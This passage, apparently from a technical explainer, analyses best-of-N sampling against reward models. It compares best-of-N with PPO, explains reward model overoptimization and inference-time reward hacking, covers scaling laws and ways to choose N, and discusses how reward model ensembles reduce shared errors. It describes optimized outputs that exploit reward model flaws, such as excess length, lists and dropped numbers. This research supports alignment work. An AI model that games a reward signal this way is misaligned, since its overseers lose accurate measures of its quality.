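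These pairings make sense given the size of the gains. On the reward scale, a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, so a 68% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points. If scores are roughly normal, going from 16 samples to 64 accounts for about a quarter of that lead, or 0.09 points for each doubling of N. Doubling the number of parameters also added about 0.09 points, though the trend was noisy. At N = 64, then, more samples and more parameters gave about the same gain for the added compute.

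### Why best-of-64 beat PPO

Best-of-64 used far more compute per question than PPO, since it browsed and wrote an answer 64 times where PPO did so once. If only one attempt per question is possible, PPO is the better choice, because best-of-1 is just the imitation model. Nakano and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning gives some benefit when inference compute is more limited. Best-of-N may overtake PPO at a small N, as OpenAI later reported that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost. Lambert argues that comparing best-of-N with PPO is still valid in some contexts, for example because one can measure the KL of both. That is true, but KL doesn't account for compute. The 68% and 58% figures show which system gave better answers, but not which method makes better use of a given amount of compute.

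Best-of-N may also help because web search results are hard to predict, and it selects an answer after the searches have been run. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more pages and keep the highest-scoring answer. OpenAI's later post also gives this as a partial explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain, but Nakano and colleagues report that the answering phase explained slightly more of the variance in reward than the browsing phase.

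As a rough estimate, suppose that each phase accounts for half the variance and that scores are normally distributed. Selecting among 64 answers written from a single set of quotations would then keep about 71% of the gain, because the gain is proportional to the standard deviation. If human preference shrank in proportion, best-of-64 would still beat the imitation model about 63% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO. So hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, but the full advantage may not carry over to tasks without browsing.

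The reward model's training data is a more serious confound. Most of the answers in that data came from the imitation model and from best-of-N, so the reward model may have been more reliable on best-of-N's answers than on PPO's. The paper provides some evidence for this. The group trained a validation reward model on a separate part of the data and found that it predicted human preference well except when reinforcement learning had optimized against a reward model.

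The summarization experiments fit this explanation only partly. The reward model that PPO overoptimized had also been trained on more best-of-N comparisons than PPO comparisons, about 7,700 against 2,600. But the three pairings above used the same reward model, and labelers judged the two methods similar at equal reward. This doesn't contradict the WebGPT result, because WebGPT didn't match its systems by reward. A fairer test would collect new comparisons on the PPO model's answers, retrain the reward model and run both methods again. Gao and colleagues later compared the methods using a synthetic judge instead of people.

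Nakano and colleagues also say that PPO needs hyperparameter tuning and best-of-N doesn't, though they did tune best-of-N's sampling temperature, 0.8, using human evaluations. They report that most PPO settings needed no tuning, but for the largest model they used human judges to compare only a couple of stopping points. A bug in how they averaged the reward model's weights affected PPO at the two smaller sizes, but not at 175 billion parameters. PPO might have done better than 58% with more work, but the paper gives no evidence that it would have matched best-of-N.

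Other researchers have also found PPO hard to get right. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces the OpenAI summarization work with the open Pythia models and documents the implementation choices that made this possible. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) notes that PPO has to keep four models loaded at once and that successful runs take more effort and resources than open-source groups can usually provide. These difficulties are good practical reasons to prefer best-of-N, but they aren't evidence that this PPO run was badly tuned.

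Tuning the imitation model had a more visible effect. Nakano and colleagues adjusted its number of training epochs and its sampling temperature, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and PPO. With a less carefully tuned baseline, PPO would have scored considerably higher than 58%. Either method's reported gain over a supervised model depends on how good that model is.

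### Why the two methods didn't add up

Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons why adding best-of-64 to the PPO model helped so little. First, PPO makes a model's outputs less varied, so the best of 64 answers improves less on a typical one. Second, PPO and best-of-N optimize the same reward model and may therefore exploit the same errors. After PPO has pushed the answers toward those errors, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 may mostly select answers that exploit them further.

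The reward scores could help distinguish these explanations. If lost variety were the problem, selection would barely raise the PPO model's reward. If the reward model's errors were the problem, the reward would rise but people wouldn't prefer the selected answers. Nakano and colleagues don't report how much selection raised the reward, or any measure of variety.

In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, best-of-8 raised the average reward on Reddit summaries by 0.30 for the supervised model and 0.19 for the PPO model, as expected if PPO had reduced the variety of the samples. But the win rate rose by 3.3 points for both models, and PPO with best-of-8 reached the higher rate, 57.5%. Selecting among samples can therefore still help after PPO. The different result in WebGPT may be due to its reward model, its longer task or its larger N. Nakano and colleagues propose changing the training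 objective to directly optimize performance under best-of-N.

### Why 98.5% on paper became 68% with people

The proxy win rate of best-of-64 against a single sample is 98.5%, but people in the WebGPT experiment preferred the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time. The proxy win rate counts a higher proxy score as a certain win, however small the difference.

Human judgments are much noisier than this. Two WebGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each labeler would have chosen the better answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. With a perfect reward model, best-of-64 would have the better answer on 98.5% of questions, but labelers would prefer it only about 83% of the time.

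The rest of the gap, from 83% to 68%, would then come from errors in the reward model. The highest-scoring of 64 answers tends to be good, but its score also tends to be too high. On the same assumptions, a human preference of 68% means that best-of-64 had the better answer on about 77% of questions.

These figures are rough because labelers' agreement was measured on ordinary comparisons, and a best-of-64 answer may differ more from a single sample than two ordinary answers do from each other. That would make the better answer easier to recognize, so noise would explain less of the gap and reward model errors would explain more. However, an answer can have the top score almost every time and still be only slightly better, and people often disagree about small differences.

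The validation reward model gives a more realistic forecast than the 98.5%. Nakano and colleagues selected each answer with the original reward model and scored it with the validation model, so errors that only the original model makes don't raise the selected answer's score. They used the pooled estimator to cover every N from one set of samples. The forecasts closely matched human preference up to N = 64. Nakano and colleagues expect the forecasts to be too high at larger N, because selection will eventually overoptimize the validation model too.

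## How answer quality falls when N is too large

As N rises, the selected answer gets a higher proxy score on average, but its actual quality often improves at first and then falls. Selection alone can cause this overoptimization, without any change to the language model. Each extra sample may be an excellent answer or one that the reward model overrates, and either can get the highest score.

Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in a thousand perfectly and gives the remaining one a higher score than all the others, although it is only of average quality. If quality is normally distributed, best-of-N gives these results:

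| N | Chance that an overrated answer wins | Average quality gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |

The gain from good answers grows roughly with the square root of log N, while the chance of drawing an overrated answer at first grows almost in proportion to N. Ordinary testing could easily miss overrated answers because a test set of 300 comparisons has only 600 answers, and probably none of them would be overrated.

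Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often someone who has overestimated the item's value. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that control robots, where a larger N makes it more likely that the selected action's predicted score is too high.

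### Why ordinary noise predicts no decline

The simplest model of an imperfect score is that the proxy reward equals the true reward X plus an independent error Z that averages zero. Gao and colleagues work out the case where both are normally distributed. X and X + Z are then jointly normal, so the best prediction of X from the proxy score s is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of X and the proxy, which is Var(X), divided by the variance of the proxy. If we measure rewards from the starting model's average,

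E[X | s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error varies as much as the true reward, the slope is one half. Best-of-64 then raises the proxy by 3.31 standard deviations of the true reward, and the true reward by 1.66. For best-of-1,000, the gains are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between the two gains grows with N, but the true reward keeps rising because noise accounts for half of the proxy gain at every N. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds for any error distribution if the error is small and bounded.

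Quality can decline if the error has a different distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, keep the error independent of quality but vary its tails. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. When the error is heavy-tailed, an extremely high proxy score probably comes from one huge error, so it is poor evidence of quality.

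Kwa and colleagues accept only answers that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of accepted answers eventually returns to the starting model's average. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. Both results apply to best-of-N, because its output distribution is a weighted average of these thresholded distributions, and the weight moves to higher thresholds as N grows. Raising N far enough therefore eliminates any gain from a smaller N when the error's tail is sufficiently heavy.

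*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that the correlation between the measure and the goal weakens only very slowly as optimization increases if the error is normally distributed, but can become negative if the error follows a power law.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but also consistent with light tails. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues' more optimistic result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they say is probably not true of real reward models.

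Gao and colleagues also attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to this dependence. A reward model learns which features go with good answers in its training data, but those features may not indicate quality in unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. With a larger N, the selected answers are more unusual, so their scores are less reliable.

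### The experiment with a synthetic judge

Measuring the decline with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project on following instructions, and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

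The starting model was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The group optimized it against each proxy, once with best-of-N and once with PPO, and tracked the gold reward. They set zero at the starting model's average and scaled gold scores to a variance of one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the results:

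Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. In the best-of-N formula, αd describes the early gain. It grows roughly with the square root of log N, as does the expected maximum of N normal scores. The loss, βd², is proportional to the KL divergence, so it eventually outgrows the gain.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different forms rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results accurately. The PPO formula is less reliable near the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

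The gold reward under best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4 nats:

| N | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. Best-of-16 gets 90% of the maximum reward with about a ninth of the samples, and best-of-1,000 falls only 5% short of the maximum but uses seven times as many samples as the optimum. But the best N is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.5, the best N would be about 6, and the whole gain would be gone by N = 147.

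Both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy reward model's parameter count. The coefficient β fell as the proxy grew, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness to optimization. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes.

More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't follow as clean a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the data didn't help. After four passes over 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

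The size of the language model mattered less. The model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that the reward model mostly determines how large N can usefully be, although the group tested only two language model sizes.

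One riddle in the paper, about what is full of holes but still holds water, shows the limits of using a synthetic judge, the gold model. A proxy with 12 million parameters selected the answers. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-30 returned a remark about stirring liquids and best-of-100 a description of a tornado, both with much lower gold scores. But at N = 30,000 the selected answer was a pothole, which got a gold score of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the larger gold model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

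Later experiments found the same rise and fall with other models. Khalaf and colleagues used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold reward for judging much smaller proxies, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold reward rose and then fell, but where a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, a single sample was best. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also finds that standard best-of-N improves and then gets worse as N increases.

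### Best-of-N and PPO under the same judge

In these experiments, PPO reached a far higher KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-N did. It gained less gold reward at a given KL divergence and began overoptimizing at a higher one. PPO updates the model at every step, and without a KL penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while best-of-N's grows only with log N.

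This doesn't make best-of-N the better method, because KL counts every change in the output distribution, even those that affect neither reward. A small change in the right place can also have a large effect on behavior while adding little KL. KL measures optimization consistently within one method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods.

The proxy score is a better basis for comparison because both methods optimize it directly. The gold rewards of best-of-N and PPO follow similar curves when plotted against the proxy score. This is consistent with Stiennon and colleagues, who reported that people judged the two methods about equal at equal reward. However, PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to match best-of-N's gold reward, but eventually reached a higher peak.

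That result is the opposite of WebGPT's, where best-of-64 improved on the imitation model by more than PPO did. WebGPT's reward model was trained on many best-of-N answers, while Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on pairs of answers sampled from the policy. Their comparison is fairer in this respect, but it uses a synthetic judge and mostly default PPO settings. It suggests that PPO can reach higher quality if each method is stopped at its peak, but it doesn't show which gives more quality for the same compute.

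The group also varied the KL penalty in PPO, using a language model and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early.

KL penalties may still be useful despite this result, because a penalized run settles at some distance from its starting point, while a run without a penalty continues past the peak unless someone stops it. PPO already slows the growth of KL by limiting each update. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

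Collecting new human comparisons during training may help more than a penalty. If developers retrain the reward model at k evenly spaced points, the PPO formula predicts an extra β · d · log k in gold reward. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same each time and that distances add up across rounds, neither of which the group tested.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarizers with direct preference optimization and two related methods, and used GPT-4 to compare their summaries with human ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. The PPO formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-N, fitted them about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than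 its exact formula.

### How preference data limits the useful N

Gao and colleagues had no law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. When K is small, the gain grows with √K, like the first term in the best-of-N formula. When K is much larger than log M, the data can't identify better answers, however hard one optimizes.

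The theory treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer has probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so on average no more than 2pM of those relevant to a prompt appear in the data. The comparisons provide no information about the other answers, whose expected reward is just the average. The best possible policy therefore picks the best of about 2pM answers, which limits the gain to

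σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The KL budget separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), the same limit that Mroueh proved for normally distributed scores. The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers can achieve a gain of this order.

Under this bound, large increases in data bring small improvements. If 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 20%, from 3.26σ to 3.90σ.

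Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, evaluated best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy size, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

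The evidence for the exact form, √(log M), is weaker. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and the statistical test found no difference between the two forms. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxies slightly better, although √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better when the labels were clean. The group also increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so M rose from 600 to 300,000. The measured benefit of more comparisons may therefore come partly from more varied prompts.

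The new law adds the amount of data to the older one, but the older law's βd² term is still needed to describe how quality falls when N is too large. In the theory, the proxy is the expected true reward of each answer given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy gives, on average, exactly the true reward it predicts, so quality levels off and never falls. Real reward models are less well calibrated, so quality can fall.

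The theory also implies that K should grow like log(pM). Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, the useful N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. This doesn't give a value of N for a particular system, because p is unknown and the bounds are loose. The reported fits also describe the height of the peak, not the N at which it occurs.

### Choosing N from held-out quality data

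The proxy score keeps rising after quality has peaked, so an operator needs a separate measure of quality to choose N. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose final answers a program can check. The paper tests three language models with two reward models of similar size, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) and Skywork (1.7 billion). The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when N increases from 1 to 256.

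| Language model | Selected by OASST | Selected by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

With OASST, the average score of the selected answer rose with N for all three language models, including the two that became less accurate. N = 1 was best for Qwen. Even Gemma did better at a smaller N, gaining 4.84 points. No single value of N would have been right for both reward models.

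If the operator can judge many answers to each prompt, WebGPT's pooled method estimates the average quality for every N up to the pool size. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune automates the search for the best N. It also requires a proxy score and a true score for every sampled answer, and it converts the proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1. Raising N slightly makes answers ranked above e^(−1/N) more probable and those ranked below it less probable. HedgeTune finds the N at which the resulting gains and losses in true reward cancel out.

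The procedure relies on a theorem that the average true reward under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but it is false for some. Suppose an answer's quality equals its proxy rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to 0.99, drops to 0 between 0.99 and 0.9999, and is 1 above that. The average quality is then 0.49 at N = 1, 0.79 at N = 16, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and almost 1 at N = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. Unless that is known, testing values of N across the whole range that compute allows is safer than stopping at the first decline.

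Operators often have a judgment of only one answer per prompt, such as a user's rating of the answer they received. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate the quality of best-of-N from such data. An answer of rank 0.9, meaning its proxy score is higher than that of 90% of samples, is 4 × 0.9³ = 2.9 times as probable under best-of-4 as under single sampling, so its rating gets a weight of 2.9 in the average. Estimating the rank requires more samples and their proxy scores, but no more ratings.

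At large N this average becomes very noisy, because only a few judged answers rank high enough to have much weight. In the GSM8K experiment, 3,973 judged prompts provided about as much information at N = 256 as 25 equally weighted ones. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise with a second model that predicts quality. For each prompt, their estimate is

predicted quality of the best-of-N answer + weight × (measured − predicted quality of the judged answer)

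The second term corrects the predictor's errors on average, even if the predictor is poor. At N = 256, weighting alone gave confidence intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as weighting combined with the predictor. However, the narrower intervals contained the true value only 75 to 90% of the time, depending on the models, instead of the intended 95%.

Choosing the N with the highest estimated quality can bring back the winner's curse, since a large N with a noisy estimate may rank highest by luck. For Qwen with OASST, this rule reduced accuracy in 73% of repeated trials, by 0.82 points on average over all trials. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a more cautious rule. It calculates a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over a single sample, adjusted for comparing several values of N, and selects the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. This rule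 reduced accuracy in only 14% of trials, by 0.19 points on average.

The cautious rule gives up some improvement when the reward model is good. With Skywork, it lowered Gemma's average gain from 22.9 to 20.6 points. Its 95% guarantee against harm holds only as the number of judged prompts becomes large, so harm was still more frequent than 5% for Qwen. Adding N = 512 to the candidates raised Qwen's rate of harm from 14% to 33%, so an operator with few judged prompts should leave very large values of N out of the search.

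## Ranking with several reward models instead of one

A smaller N limits the damage from answers that the reward model overrates. Another approach is to score each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, so that if one overrates an answer, the others can lower its combined score. This works only if the models make different errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much separately trained reward models differ and how much ensembles improve best-of-N and RLHF.

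### Equally accurate models, different choices

Preference data doesn't fully determine a reward model. Two models can predict held-out comparisons equally well and still score unusual answers very differently, a problem known as underspecification. Best-of-N exposes these differences because it picks the highest-scoring answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, the group then fine-tuned every model into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size.

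The three tasks were the Reddit summaries used by Stiennon and colleagues, replies from a helpful assistant, and news summaries scored for whether the article supports them. N went up to 64 for Reddit summaries and 32 for assistant replies. On held-out comparisons for these two tasks, the accuracies of the 25 models of a given size had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

Their choices varied much more. Given the same 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds chose the same one only 39 to 45% of the time, depending on the task and model size. Two models with the same pretraining seed agreed 55 to 70% of the time. Random choices would agree about 6% of the time.

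Two models can choose different answers that are equally good, so comparing their scores is more informative than comparing their choices. When a 3-billion-parameter model selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the selected summaries scored 2.21 points higher on average than single samples, according to that same model. The gain was 1.96 points when other models with the same pretraining seed did the scoring, and 1.68 points with models from other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that made the selection. The share was about a fifth for the smallest models, so larger reward models didn't solve the problem. All of these models learned from the same comparisons, so the test can't detect errors that they share.

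### How an ensemble ranks answers

Each reward model in the ensemble scores every candidate, a rule combines each candidate's scores into one number, and best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest number. Eisenstein and colleagues tried four rules: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The last two are conservative because they penalize a candidate for one low score or a wide spread of scores.

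These rules can give different results. Suppose three new reward models score three of the bicycle summaries: the accurate A, the vague B, and D, which is long and includes an invented detail.

| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
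| D | 4.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.70 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.34 |

The mean selects D because Model 1 greatly overrates it. The median and the mean minus the standard deviation both select A. The minimum selects B, whose scores are neither high nor very low. In this example the minimum avoids the bad summary but misses the best one.

A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so each model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. If Model 3 added two points to each of its scores above, it would rank the three summaries as before, but the minimum would select A instead of B. Such shifts can also change which candidate is selected by the median or by the mean minus the standard deviation. They don't change the selection by the mean, because a shift in one model moves every candidate's mean by the same amount.

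Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss for each comparison:

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ) + η ( r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected) )²

The first term is the usual loss, and the second penalizes pairs whose scores don't sum to zero. (The paper writes the objective as something to maximize, so the plus sign it prints before the second term should be a minus.) With η = 0.01, the penalty barely affects the differences between scores but pulls every model toward the same zero point. The reward models for news summaries don't need this penalty because they learn from individually labeled examples instead of comparisons. Each example is a pair of texts with a label for whether the first supports the second.

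### Gains under best-of-N and under RLHF

The group compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of the first kind shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed, while members of the second kind each had their own pretraining seed. The group evaluated the results mainly with a larger reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same preference data. The table shows how often T5-XXL scored the best-of-N answer above a single sample from the starting model, with each ensemble using the mean of its members' scores.

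| Task and reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, N = 64: 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, N = 32: 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

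Ensembles with different pretraining seeds scored 2.5 to 5.8 points higher than single models and 1.1 to 3.6 points higher than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. The rule for combining scores mattered less. For Reddit summaries with the largest models and different pretraining seeds, win rates ranged from 88.3% using the minimum to 90.0% using the mean.

T5-XXL may share errors with the smaller models, so the group also used PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't seen the preference data, to judge the results for the largest reward models. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models on both tasks. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were significantly better than those with different fine-tuning seeds for Reddit summaries, but not for assistant replies.

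These gains take extra compute, because any five-member ensemble has to score each candidate five times, and using different pretraining seeds also requires five pretraining runs. A single larger reward model is sometimes a better use of the same compute. On Reddit summaries, five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total) did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% and 85.3%). Five of the smallest models did much worse than a single 770-million-parameter model (72.1% and 79.2%). On assistant replies, though, the ensemble of 770-million-parameter models beat the single 3-billion-parameter model by 1.3 points.

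The differences between ensembles mattered more under RLHF, because training moved the language model much farther from its starting point than best-of-N did. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score on Reddit summaries, using reward models with 770 million parameters and the mean rule. A smaller KL penalty β means stronger optimization.

| Reward | Best-of-64 | RLHF, β = 0.03 | RLHF, β = 0.01 |
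|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.28 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 0.34 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 0.55 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Reducing the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered quality for the single model and for the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, while the ensemble with different pretraining seeds kept improving. With the smallest reward models, however, quality fell sharply for all three. Overoptimization under RLHF was greater when measured with PaLM 2 than with T5-XXL, so the scores in the last two columns are probably too favorable.

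Best-of-N performance never started to decline in these experiments. The evidence that ensembles fail to prevent overoptimization therefore comes from RLHF, and the best-of-N results show only that ensembles improve selection up to N = 64.

### Errors that every member shares

If all three reward models in the bicycle example gave D two extra points, D would win under every rule. The extra points would not change the spread of D's scores, so they would go undetected even under the conservative rules.

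Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind by inspecting the language models after RLHF, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds prevented none of them:

- About half of the assistant's replies became lists. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to this length.
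- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that claims less is easier to support. Ensembles brought little improvement on this task, and different pretraining seeds had almost no advantage.

Best-of-N can exploit the same errors, but only with answers that the starting model already writes. This may not limit it much. If 8% of the starting model's replies were lists, a set of 32 samples would contain at least one list 93% of the time, and an ensemble that strongly favored lists would select one.

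Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers close to the training data but underestimate it for answers far from the data, where all the models may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

Building an ensemble's members on different pretrained models helps because some errors come from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, even when the preference data is the same. Reward models also slightly favor answers written by their own base model, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025). But *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) finds that base models' distinct biases become more uniform after reward model training. If training on the same preferences makes the members more alike, even those built on very different base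 models could share errors learned from that data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose there are J reward models on a common scale, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of their mean error is then

σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

If the reward models' errors are uncorrelated, averaging five models reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 60%, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%.

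Their bound for best-of-N also depends on the variance of the mean error across models. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected answer's expected quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most 2√(2v log N), where v is an upper bound on that variance. For normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.5 between models, averaging five models lowers this limit by 23% compared with using one, and averaging an unlimited number lowers it by 29%.

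Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the reward models share. If every model gives an answer a high score, the answer may be excellent, or the models may all overrate it by the same amount. Telling these cases apart requires an outside judge. But if the judge is noisy, comparing each model's score with the judge's adds the judge's error to every estimate, which looks exactly like an error the models share. They propose using two judges whose errors are independent, such as an exact answer checker and a separate model, and keeping only the errors that show up with both.

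### More favorable results with synthetic labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They used the synthetic setup of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and main proxy models of 44 million parameters. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labelers.

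Coste et al. (2023) tested best-of-N with ensembles of reward models up to N = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the original policy. They ranked responses by the ensemble's mean score, its minimum score, or its mean minus a multiple of the variance. All three rules improved on single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. They saw overoptimization only when they used the mean with noisy labels.

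These percentages compare gold scores at N = 12,500, where the gold score from a single reward model may be well past its peak. An operator who chose N carefully would probably gain less from the ensemble. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which lowered quality considerably. An ensemble of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

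Both studies find that ensembles help best-of-N, and their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues needed conservative rules at an N almost 200 times larger than any that Eisenstein and colleagues tried, and a larger N makes it much more likely that the samples include a response that a single faulty reward model overrates. The type of label error probably matters too. Randomly flipped labels don't consistently favor any feature, so each model may fit them differently, but if human labelers tend to prefer longer answers, every model in the ensemble learns that same bias. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues are therefore the better guide for a system trained on human preferences.

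### Weighted ensembles and cheaper alternatives

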